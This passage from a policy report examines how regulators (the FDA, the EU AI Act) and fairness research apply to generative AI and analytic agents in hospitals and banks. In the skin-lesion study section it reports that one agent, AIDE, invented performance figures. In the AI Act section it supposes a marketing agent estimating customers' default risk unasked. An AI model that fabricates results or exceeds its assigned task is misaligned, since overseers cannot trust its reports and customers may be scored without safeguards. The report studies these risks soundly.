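| Safety | Recognising danger | How soon the device escalates a worsening case; false reassurance; too many or too few referrals |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift; needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration and deference | False confidence where evidence is disputed or outdated |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task accuracy | Guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
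| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function; units; implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive wording, encouragement of over-reliance |
| Generalisability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, reordered inputs, long conversations |
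| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits; noticing tool errors; human checks before irreversible steps |

Reproducibility would be easy to test on the follow-up agent. The hospital could run it 20 times on the same day's discharges, shuffle the rows, reword the instruction, and count how many of the 40 names appear every time. Deciding how many should appear every time is harder. Manufacturers would have to set their acceptance criteria before testing, but Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA offers no method for deriving those criteria when a device's outputs vary by design. Lenz says the agency should arguably have settled this before discussing how to assess risk. The objection is fair, because a stability rate of 90% would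 offer little reassurance if the other 10% included the sickest patients.

To check subgroup performance, testers would compare results across the groups in the table. Accents and dialects matter most for devices that talk to patients. For an agent that reads records, missing test results and telephone numbers are probably the bigger danger.

The agentic element is the most relevant to the errors that analytic agents make. For example, if a ward changes its code in the hospital database, a query may return no patients from that ward. A competent agent would recognise this as a fault rather than report that the ward had nobody to call. Covington notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agentic systems but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

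None of the ten elements is devoted to whether an explanation is faithful or whether an outsider could reconstruct a run from its records, so a device could do well on all of them and still be hard to audit.

The FDA also considers who should grade the tests. Graders should be independent of both the company seeking clearance and the model's developer, and this would apply even when the grader is a language model. With public benchmarks, a model may have seen the answers in training, the leading models may all score near the maximum, and the questions may not represent real patients.

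### Clinical confirmation and monitoring

Because benchmarks may not predict performance in real care, the FDA describes five ways to confirm it, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. run the device on data from past patients
2. run it alongside care but hide its outputs from staff, known as shadow deployment
3. have trained actors play patients
4. have clinicians judge its outputs on real cases
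5. carry out a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial

Not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment would suit the follow-up agent well, because nurses who act on its list may prevent the readmissions it predicted, making correct predictions look wrong. The hospital could record the list for a month without showing it to staff, then check which patients were readmitted. This would not show whether nurses trust the list too much.

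When no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The median clinician is probably the easier standard to meet, so the choice of comparison could decide whether a device passes.

After release, a company could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and monitor for gradual changes in performance, known as drift. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if companies do more of this monitoring. Innolitics, which sells testing services, strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody foresaw. Lenz replies that the FDA has offered similar trades before but been reluctant to make them in practice, and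 that some of the monitoring might need new legal authority.

Monitoring also finds errors only after they have reached patients, and it can be slow. If one output in 1,000 is seriously wrong and clinicians review 200 random outputs a month, they will find such an error about once every five months. The exchange therefore makes more sense for a tool that drafts reminders than for one that adjusts insulin doses.

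Under the FDA's last main proposal, the developer of a foundation model could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for subgroups and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission but would still have to prove that their own device works. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this file to the ones that makers of gel capsules use to tell the FDA their ingredients without revealing them to the drug companies that buy the capsules. A model developer with millions of other customers may not bother to submit a file, and the FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose.

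### Replies from industry, physicians and hospitals

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is among the most detailed. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It argues that without these, two companies could rate similar products differently. It also worries that abrupt jumps in requirements would encourage companies to design products to avoid a stricter category instead of reducing risk.

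The Chamber rejects "competency" as too general. It asks the FDA to test defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, so that a good result does not imply humanlike ability. The FDA's plan already partly meets this concern, because it would select elements to fit each device's intended use. The Chamber also opposes any presumption that tools for patients are riskier, and points out that information to discuss at a later appointment differs greatly from an instruction to change a dose today.

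The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups went further and want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This is consistent with the AMA's position in 2025, when it told the federal government that it supported limits on doctors' liability for errors made by AI.

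The providers' argument is convincing for a finished product that a hospital buys and uses as directed, because a doctor cannot test a vendor's model across thousands of cases. The argument is weaker for an analytic agent that a hospital's own data team builds on a general-purpose model. The team chooses the prompts, tools and patient data, so for most purposes the hospital is the developer. The company that trained the underlying model may not know the agent exists.

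Patient advocates and some researchers want wider oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but do not always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, called for more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

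### Changing a device after clearance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is awkward for software that changes every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA clears the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

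One recent example is the plan for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the permitted changes: default values and clinical definitions, new insulin products, extra dosing features, the interface, and new ways to enter data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose, and must not alter core clinical decisions. The company must pass all its automated tests, allow no incorrect unit conversions, tell users what has changed and keep a full audit trail. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety needs a new submission, and skipping it would break the law, according to the clearance letter (FDA, 2025).

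Such a plan works when a company can list its changes. The list could plausibly include a move to a newer language model if the company specified the tests in advance. However, the vendor may update the model without telling the device maker, and the FDA's discussion paper also invites comment on this problem. An agent that writes new analysis code on every run is even harder to fit into a plan, because each run is in effect a change. The hospital or vendor would have to keep the code the same between runs, or define limits narrow enough to test.

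### Did the FDA clear a generative AI device?

Published accounts of UpDoc conflict. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc's maker announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared it. The company calls it the first software device with patient-facing large language models. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, later told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them enabled by generative AI. MedTech Dive also wrote that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

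The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281 and classed it as a drug dose calculator, according to the agency's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) links the June announcement to that clearance. The decision summary describes a conversation service called "UpDoc Agent", through which patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. Separate software computes the insulin instructions from a treatment plan that a clinician has set. Neither the decision summary nor the clearance documents mention AI or a language model, and the company did no clinical testing for the clearance.

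The FDA cleared the product as an insulin calculator with a conversational way to enter data. If the company describes its technology correctly, a regulated device containing generative AI is on the US market, and MedTech Dive's statement is wrong. The spokesperson's statement is defensible only if the FDA does not count a device as "generative AI-enabled" when its language model is not part of the dosing decision. The public records do not show whether the FDA made this distinction, or which language model, if any, it reviewed.

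The language model still has to extract the facts that the calculator uses. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics argues that the main risk is a failure to extract the right facts, rather than an invented dose. If a patient says that their reading was 180 yesterday and 110 today, and the model stores 180 as today's, the calculator will apply a correct formula to the wrong number. UpDoc keeps dated histories of readings, doses and changes to the treatment plan, which would help a clinician trace such an error.

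UpDoc achieves reproducibility by not letting the agent choose the method. Reproducibility cannot be assured in the same way when an analytic agent selects its own variables and fits its own model, although a hospital could have the agent write a script once and then reuse that script unchanged.

An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies offer some products to patients without prior authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

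### Analysis outside device law

An agent that is not a medical device can still fall under other health rules, including discrimination law. Three sets of rules and proposals directly concern how people document or test its analysis.

Federal health-technology officials finalised a rule requiring developers of electronic health record systems to make certain information about AI tools available to doctors and other users, as the AMA describes. The rule applies to certified systems, and the information includes a predictive tool's purpose, training data and performance. Developers must disclose this for the tools they supply, so a hospital that connects its own agent to the records may not get such information from anyone. In December 2025 the same officials proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so hospitals should not base their own controls on them.

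The second concerns evidence about medicines. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Covington still described it as a draft in August 2026. Under the draft, a company would state the question the AI helps answer, define the AI's role, assess the risk, then plan and run tests to show that the output is credible enough for that role. Risk depends on how much the AI's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Suppose an agent decides which participants in a drug trial had heart attacks. If the company relies on the agent's classifications alone, it would need much stronger proof that they are credible than if cardiologists also reviewed every case.

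In July 2025, the European Commission proposed stricter rules for making medicines in draft Annex 22, which would add to the EU's existing manufacturing rules and is separate from the EU AI Act. For critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models from those uses, though manufacturers could use them elsewhere if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking the output. The final text may differ. As drafted, the annex would bar an agent from deciding whether a batch of medicine is fit for release, but it seems to allow an agent to help write a fixed program that people then test and approve.

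## What does the EU's AI Act add in both sectors?

The EU's AI Act adds binding duties, enforced by fines, for AI that assesses people for credit, life and health insurance, or certain health services. The duties also cover AI in many medical devices. Most of them do not apply yet, because in July 2026 EU legislators postponed them to December 2027 for these assessments and to August 2028 for medical devices.

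The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, and a bank can be both. A large company that breaches the main duties of either role can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

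### Which systems are high-risk

The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws require an outside body to assess before sale. One of these laws covers medical devices, and it generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

AI is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Four of those uses matter here:

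- deciding whether people qualify for essential public services, including healthcare, when a public authority or someone acting for it uses the system
- evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance
- classifying emergency calls, dispatching help and triaging emergency patients

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain what these uses cover. The guidelines are not binding. The compliance-software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

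Under the draft, a system built mainly to detect financial fraud is not high-risk, even if a bank later uses its output in a credit score. A system that only sets interest rates is not high-risk either, but one that also assesses creditworthiness is. The high-risk class also excludes systems that assess companies' credit. In insurance, the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page of examples, classes systems that price health policies as high-risk, but not systems that check claims. This distinction is odd, since wrongly refusing a claim can harm a patient as much as overcharging for the policy.

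A provider can exempt a listed system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, refines work a person has finished, or checks past decisions for unusual patterns. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's finances, health or behaviour, so it includes credit scoring.

The European Commission would also assess linked components, including agentic ones, as a single system. A bank therefore could not avoid the rules by splitting a scoring agent into separate parts for reading payslips, calculating ratios and ranking applicants.

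Adding a human reviewer does not change a scoring system's classification under the AI Act either. An agent that evaluates creditworthiness is high-risk whether it recommends cuts or makes them. Under the OCC's framework, by contrast, a bank can lower an agent's risk tier by having a credit officer approve its list.

It is less clear whether the credit-limit agent does that. The draft treats higher credit-card limits as an essential service, except on premium cards. It excludes systems that only monitor existing loans for internal prudential purposes. The agent looks for likely defaults among existing customers, but the bank uses the results to reduce their credit. That goes beyond internal monitoring, so the agent is probably high-risk.

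The hospital's follow-up agent is harder to classify. The European Commission excludes from this category systems that identify people in need of preventive care, as long as nobody uses the results to prioritise or exclude those people, but it includes systems that ration home-care hours. The follow-up agent stops at the fortieth name, which looks like rationing. A public hospital could argue that nobody has to qualify for a telephone call. A private hospital that does not act for a public authority falls outside this category, though its agent could still be a medical device.

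### The duties behind the four properties

The Act does not use this report's four headings, but several of its articles correspond to them.

On fairness, Article 10 requires providers to document how they collected, cleaned and combined the data they used to train and test a system. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights, and act on what they find, but the Act sets no maximum gap between subgroups. If the credit-limit agent drops accounts with no recorded income, the bank would need to know this and check whom it affects.

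To check for bias, a bank may need sensitive data such as customers' ethnicity, which EU data-protection law restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also widened an existing permission to use such data. The permission now covers deployers as well as providers, and systems that are not high-risk as well as those that are. It applies only if the check is strictly necessary and cannot be done effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

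Two further conditions are awkward for agents. No other party may have access to the data, so a bank could be in breach if its agent sends an ethnicity column to a language model on a vendor's servers. The bank must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, so a later auditor may be unable to repeat the fairness test.

Several of the Act's provisions address explainability. Under Article 13, providers must give deployers instructions that cover a system's limits, its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and helps them notice when they are trusting it too much. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people.

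Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, or decisions for which other EU law already grants a right to an explanation, as data-protection law does for some automated decisions.

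Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to requiring reproducibility. It requires systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their life. Consistent performance does not mean identical results, and the article does not clearly forbid two equally accurate runs from cutting different customers' credit limits. It does require providers of systems that keep learning to address feedback loops, such as limit cuts that lead to further cuts.

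For auditability, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for credit or health systems the article does not specify whether they include prompts, code or the data an agent read. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for credit disputes, which can take years to reach court. Banks keep the logs as part of the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

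Finally, Article 27 requires some deployers to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These are deployers that use AI to score people's credit or price their life or health insurance, and public bodies that use most other Annex III systems. They must describe who could be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. A bank may already have much of this in its data-protection assessment, which the Omnibus lets it reuse.

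### Who is responsible for an agent

The Act has no separate category for agents, so responsibility depends on who built the system and for what purpose.

| Arrangement | Likely provider | Deployer | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent builds a scoring model, which the bank uses | Bank | Bank | Is the agent part of the high-risk system? |
| The bank builds an agent that scores applicants itself | Bank | Bank | Does Article 10 cover the language model's training data? |
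| The bank buys an agent sold for credit scoring | Vendor | Bank | How much can the bank change before it becomes the provider? |
| The bank scores applicants with a general-purpose agent whose vendor clearly excludes this | Bank | Bank | Does a prompt change the agent's purpose? |
| The same, but the vendor does not clearly exclude it | Vendor | Bank | Will the vendor accept that it is the provider? |

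When an agent builds a model that the bank then runs unchanged, the agent's role is much like a programmer's. If the agent refits the model every month or chooses the inputs for each applicant, the Commission might well treat the two as one system. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a fixed rule that selects every account above 90% of its limit is probably not an AI system, even if an agent proposed it. A simple regression is a borderline case.

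Refitting could also require a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, the Act allows changes without a new assessment if the provider specified them in the original one. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans and is just as poorly suited to an agent that writes new code on every run.

When an agent reads and grades applications itself, the language model's training data is a problem because the bank usually cannot inspect it. Article 10 covers only test data when a system is developed without training, and the bank could argue that it trained nothing. A supervisor could respond that the agent depends on a trained model. The Omnibus amended the relevant paragraphs but did not resolve this question. It does require the bank and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical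 access the bank needs, and a breach can now lead to a fine.

Responsibility for a general-purpose agent can depend on how the vendor markets it. The European Commission would treat an agent as high-risk if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost any task, unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show loan officers using the product. If the exclusion is genuine and a bank changes the agent's purpose to credit scoring, the bank becomes the provider.

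The bank then takes on the provider's duties with little help. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must normally give the new provider documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But a vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors therefore have a good reason to exclude credit and health uses, so a bank should settle the matter by contract before it builds anything.

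It is also unclear what counts as changing the purpose. A loan officer might paste 50 applications into a general-purpose agent and ask for a ranking. The officer has not altered the product, and the Act defines its purpose by what the provider says about it. But if a prompt never counts as changing the purpose, a bank could score applicants without anyone taking on the provider's duties. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how these roles are allocated.

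The European Commission's AI Office could supervise the company that sells an agent while a financial supervisor oversees the bank that uses it. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not over systems that financial institutions provide under financial supervision.

### Current dates and missing standards

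The Omnibus became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley reports. The dates are now:

- 2 August 2026 for the Act in general, including the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot
- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk duties on Annex III uses, such as credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for the same duties on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices

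A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. If a vendor has lawfully supplied one unit by then, it can keep supplying the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a public hospital's agent, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Banks have an incentive to launch agents before December 2027, although the exemption may not last long. The European Parliament and Council do not say whether replacing an agent's language model is a significant change, but it seems likely to count as one.

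A refused applicant probably cannot yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The Omnibus did not postpone that article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines "high-risk" does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also supports this reading.

Companies also lack most of the technical standards they need. A provider that follows an officially published "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A bank therefore has no complete set of standards for deciding how much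 logging or accuracy is enough.

### Burden, delay and fit with agents

Critics disagree about whether the Act is too demanding or too late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gained time. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Both descriptions are fair. Smaller companies get simpler documentation, and the Commission can limit duties on medical devices where device law already gives equivalent protection. A large bank gets more time but has much the same duties.

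Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were glad of the extra time. The people they assess will wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protections. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late standards and unprepared national authorities. These are good reasons to postpone the accuracy requirements, since companies don't know what level of accuracy will satisfy them, but weaker reasons to postpone keeping logs or assessing who could be harmed, which a bank can do without a European standard.

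The objection that the Act fits agents poorly is more serious. The Act relies on the provider fixing a system's purpose before release, whereas an agent can take on a new task with each instruction. Defenders can point out that the law deliberately regulates uses rather than technologies, and that the Commission's approach to linked components already covers agents. That approach deals with a bank that splits up a scoring system, but it does less about an agent whose task changes during a run. For example, a bank might deploy an agent to group customers for marketing, which is not a high-risk use, and the agent might then estimate each customer's risk of default without being asked to. If someone in lending later reuses that estimate, the bank may have a credit score that nobody intended to create and that has not gone through any of the Act's checks.

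## How is fairness measured, and can an agent be instructed to achieve it?

Fairness can be measured in several ways, and the same list can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. A bank or hospital therefore has to choose a measure before it can tell an agent to meet it. In a 2026 test of such instructions, even detailed ones did not make the agents' models fairer. Since July 2026, US federal credit regulations have prohibited only intentional discrimination, not unintended unequal outcomes, although several states go further.

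### Four measures

The selection-rate ratio compares how often two groups receive a good outcome. If a lender approves 45% of applicants in one group and 60% in another, the ratio is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact, where a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on one group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) uses the same threshold to test algorithms, so the lender's ratio of 0.75 would fail its test.

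The ratio is easy to compute but depends on which outcome the bank counts. Suppose the credit-limit agent cuts limits on 2% of accounts in one group and 5% in another. Comparing the shares that keep their limits, 98% and 95%, gives a ratio of 0.97, which is close to parity, yet customers in the second group are two and a half times as likely to have their limits cut. The ratio also does not account for whether the people affected would have defaulted.

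Error rates take that into account. The false-positive rate is the share of reliable payers whose limits the agent cuts, and the miss rate is the share of future defaulters it leaves off the list. Error rates are equal when both figures are the same in every group. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends choosing between the two rates by the harm each error does. By that reasoning, the bank should watch false positives most closely, because they take credit from people who would have paid. The hospital should watch misses, because a patient its follow-up agent leaves out gets no call.

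Calibration means a score has the same meaning in every group. Among customers with a predicted default risk of 8%, about 8% should default, whichever group they belong to.

The subgroup gap can apply to any of these measures, to overall accuracy, or to the quality of explanations. An agent could close the gap by making its predictions worse for the better-served group, because the gap does not measure how well any group is served.

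### Why the measures conflict

When groups default at different rates, no imperfect list can satisfy all of these measures. Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that defaults, and let the predictive value be the share of listed customers who default. For any group and any method of choosing the list:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − predictive value)/(predictive value) × (1 − miss rate)

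Suppose the predictive value is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.3 in both groups, but 20% of one group default and 40% of the other. The equation gives false-positive rates of about 12% and 31%.

The difference comes from the groups' default rates. In a group of 1,000 with 200 defaulters, the agent catches 140. Since only 60% of the people it lists are defaulters, it also lists 93 of the 800 reliable payers, or 12%. In the other group, it catches 280 of the 400 defaulters and wrongly lists 187 of the 600 reliable payers, or 31%. To equalize the two rates, the bank would have to let the predictive value or the miss rate differ between groups.

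Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a threshold with equal predictive value for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

Calibrated scores have the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With one threshold for everyone, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 brings both of its error rates to about 27%, close to the first group's. But if the score predicted default, the bank would cut the credit limit of someone with a 35% risk in the second group and not that of someone with a 45% risk in the first. If the groups were racial, US credit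 law would probably treat this as intentional discrimination.

Error rates can also improve without anyone being better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a group's false-positive rate can fall when predictions for that group get worse. It can also fall when low-risk people join the group, even though the same people are still misclassified. A card issuer could therefore lower its false-positive rate for a group by signing up low-risk customers, without restoring any of the credit limits it had wrongly cut.

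No calculation can decide which measure should take priority. For the credit-limit agent, the false-positive rate seems a reasonable choice, alongside a check of calibration, because it measures how often the bank harms customers without good cause. The bank should also question the base rates. If earlier limit cuts pushed some customers into default, the higher default rate in their group is partly a result of the bank's own decisions.

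### How analytic choices create bias

Every measure that compares predictions with recorded outcomes depends on what was recorded. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a US algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs, which it used as a stand-in for illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the Black patients received lower scores. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites the case to show how the choice of one variable can build an existing inequality into predictions. Such a score can be perfectly calibrated for cost in both groups and still understate illness in one of them.

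An agent that chooses its own prediction target could easily repeat the mistake of using cost to measure need. Suppose a hospital asks it which discharged patients will need the most care. Cost is an obvious target because billing records are numeric and fairly complete, whereas someone has to decide how to define illness. But patients who cannot afford follow-up appointments would have low costs, so the agent would underestimate how much care they need. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare the agent's scores with a separate measure of need, such as each patient's number of chronic conditions.

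Fairness also depends on the choice of input variables, and language models often choose badly. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten models to write programs that predict outcomes such as creditworthiness, insurance charges and reoffending. The prompts listed the available variables and let the model choose. On average, the programs used a sensitive variable such as race, sex or age about 88% of the time. The models were selective. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive variables but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as a person's favourite colour. Every program in the sample that the researchers checked by hand treated the sensitive variables as ordinary predictors, with no correction for bias.

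The 88% figure has several limitations. Most of the ten models were fairly small, and the prompts explicitly allowed them to use any variable. Bui and colleagues also measured the risk of discrimination rather than its effects, and counted age as sensitive even though US law lets lenders use it in statistically sound credit-scoring systems. The law makes no such exception for race, however, and a bank cannot assume that an agent will distinguish between the two.

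Removing the sensitive columns would prevent the most obvious violations, but it would not have helped in Obermeyer's case, where the bias came through cost. It can also make bias harder to find, because an agent without group data cannot calculate gaps between subgroups.

### Telling an agent to be fair

Richter and colleagues tested whether instructions help. They asked two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to build models that classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The agents trained their models on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of more than 17,000 images with skin-tone labels. To stop the agents from relying on remembered solutions, the researchers renamed and shuffled the columns. They then tested the finished models on 656 separate images, balanced between light and dark skin.

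The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They measured fairness by the gap in AUC between skin tone groups.

Each agent ran seven times on each of four instructions, for 56 runs in all. The simplest read like a request from a dermatologist and did not mention fairness. Another added "Be fair towards skin tone." A more precise version asked for a minimal AUC gap without a loss of overall performance, and the most detailed also suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training. The researchers then read the programs to see what the agents had done about skin tone:

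| Instruction | AIDE's programs | MLZero's programs |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | Ignored the skin-tone column | About half used skin tone as an ordinary input |
| "Be fair" | Ignored the skin-tone column | Used skin tone as an input; reweighted diagnoses but not skin tones |
| Minimise the AUC gap | 3 of 7 measured the gap correctly and tried to reduce it | Much the same as above; 2 reported AUC by group |
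| Minimise the gap, with suggested methods | All 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 reweighted by skin tone |

More detailed instructions changed the code, especially AIDE's, but did not make the models fairer. Every model scored at least ten points lower in AUC than a panel of three dermatologists. The agents' models were also less accurate and less fair than the expert-written programs, and their results varied much more from run to run. On the darkest skin, the models often performed close to chance. Giving those images more weight did not help, because the models had barely learned to tell malignant lesions from benign ones in that group.

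The experts used the same source of training images, so a shortage of data does not fully explain the difference. One difference in method was that the experts chose among saved versions of a model during training. They kept the version whose weaker result, either overall AUC or AUC gap, was best. The fairest expert program used this rule with a dataset that excluded duplicate and faulty images. An agent could do both, but the instructions did not describe the selection rule.

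AIDE invented performance figures before the researchers fixed its bug, so a dermatologist could not have relied on its reports to reveal such a problem.

The experiment covered only one medical task and two agents, and each run gave the agent only 20 steps to improve its program. The agents used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, which are now far behind the best models. Newer models would probably write better code, and some might find the experts' selection rule without help. The results are therefore weak evidence about what the best current agents can do, though they still give hospitals good reason to measure fairness after asking an agent for it. Richter and colleagues plan to test more agents, language models and tasks.

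### Changing only a person's group

Another kind of experiment changes only a person's group. If the model's advice changes by more than its normal variation between runs, the group must be the cause.

The largest medical example is a study by Omar and colleagues (2025), summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They took 1,000 emergency cases, wrote each in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine language models. The models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. Clinical guidelines did not justify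 these differences, which appeared in all nine models.

Other tests suggest that the pattern depends on the model and the task, so a hospital cannot rely on a result for one model when it uses another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients but rated women as needing less pain medication.

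In lending, Bowen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models recommended rejecting Black mortgage applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones. An instruction to avoid bias removed most of the difference in approvals. This result seems more encouraging than the skin-lesion experiment, but the task was much easier because the models only had to ignore an applicant's race, whereas Richter's agents had to build something that worked equally well for two groups. Even the simpler instruction may not work reliably in practice. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) cites hiring research by Karvonen and Marks in which similar instructions worked in bare test cases but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail.

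Morla and colleagues ran a newer test covering hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote profiles with no demographic content and gave each one six names in turn, to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Across four models and 7,909 decisions, they found small but consistent differences only in hiring, where names that suggested white men got the lowest scores. Such tests usually find the opposite. The differences were at most about a third of the standard deviation between repeated calls. Three of the four models came from one company, so the result may not apply widely.

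They also found a statistical error that could affect other tests. In an earlier draft of their paper, they compared the spread of scores across six names with the difference between two repeated runs, and treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers, so the expected ratio is about 2.25 even without bias. A bank that compares many groups and underestimates random variation can therefore find discrimination where there is none.

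Name-swap tests cannot isolate race, because names also suggest social class. More importantly for an analytic agent, they test how a language model responds to a person, while the credit-limit agent may never read anyone's name. If its fitted score leaves out race, changing a customer's race in the table cannot change the result, so the score would pass the test even if it penalised spending at pawnshops used mostly by one group. Swapping is useful when the language model itself reads files and assigns grades. When an agent writes a program instead, the bank also needs to compare outcomes and errors across real groups.

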